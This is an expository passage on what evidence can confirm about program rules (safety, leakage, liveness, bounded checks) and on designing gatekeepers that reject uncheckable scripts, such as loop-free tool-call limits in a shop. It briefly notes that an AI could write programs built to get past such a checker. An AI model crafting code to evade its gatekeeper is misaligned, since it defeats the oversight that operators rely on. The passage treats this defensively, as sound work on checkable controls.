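| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never does a forbidden thing | yes | no |
| Its output is the same whatever the secret is | no | no |
| It eventually answers every request | no | no |
| Any of these, judged only on the first *T* steps | yes | yes |

Watching a program is enough to catch a forbidden action, but however long the program has behaved well, its next step may be forbidden. Leaks are harder to confirm. If the program has published a line in a run where the secret is 0 but nothing yet in a run where the secret is 1, it may be leaking the secret, or the second run may just be slower. A time limit of *T* steps makes every rule checkable, but for some programs, a checker that is always right must do about as much work as running the program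 for all *T* steps.

These results concern the worst case. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle comes from programs built to cause it rather than from typical ones. An AI could write such programs to get past the gatekeeper, but the gatekeeper can reject any program it can't check. The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that approves every safe program and no unsafe ones. It still allows one that approves every program it must approve and rejects every unsafe one, provided that some checkable set includes all the required programs and no unsafe ones. Such a gatekeeper may reject safe programs that nobody needs.

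The shop can arrange this, for example, by accepting only scripts that have at most 20 tool calls and no loops, and by requiring the refund limit to hold after each call. A checker can decide every such case with a little arithmetic. It would reject the Goldbach script because it contains a loop, so nobody has to determine whether the conjecture is true.
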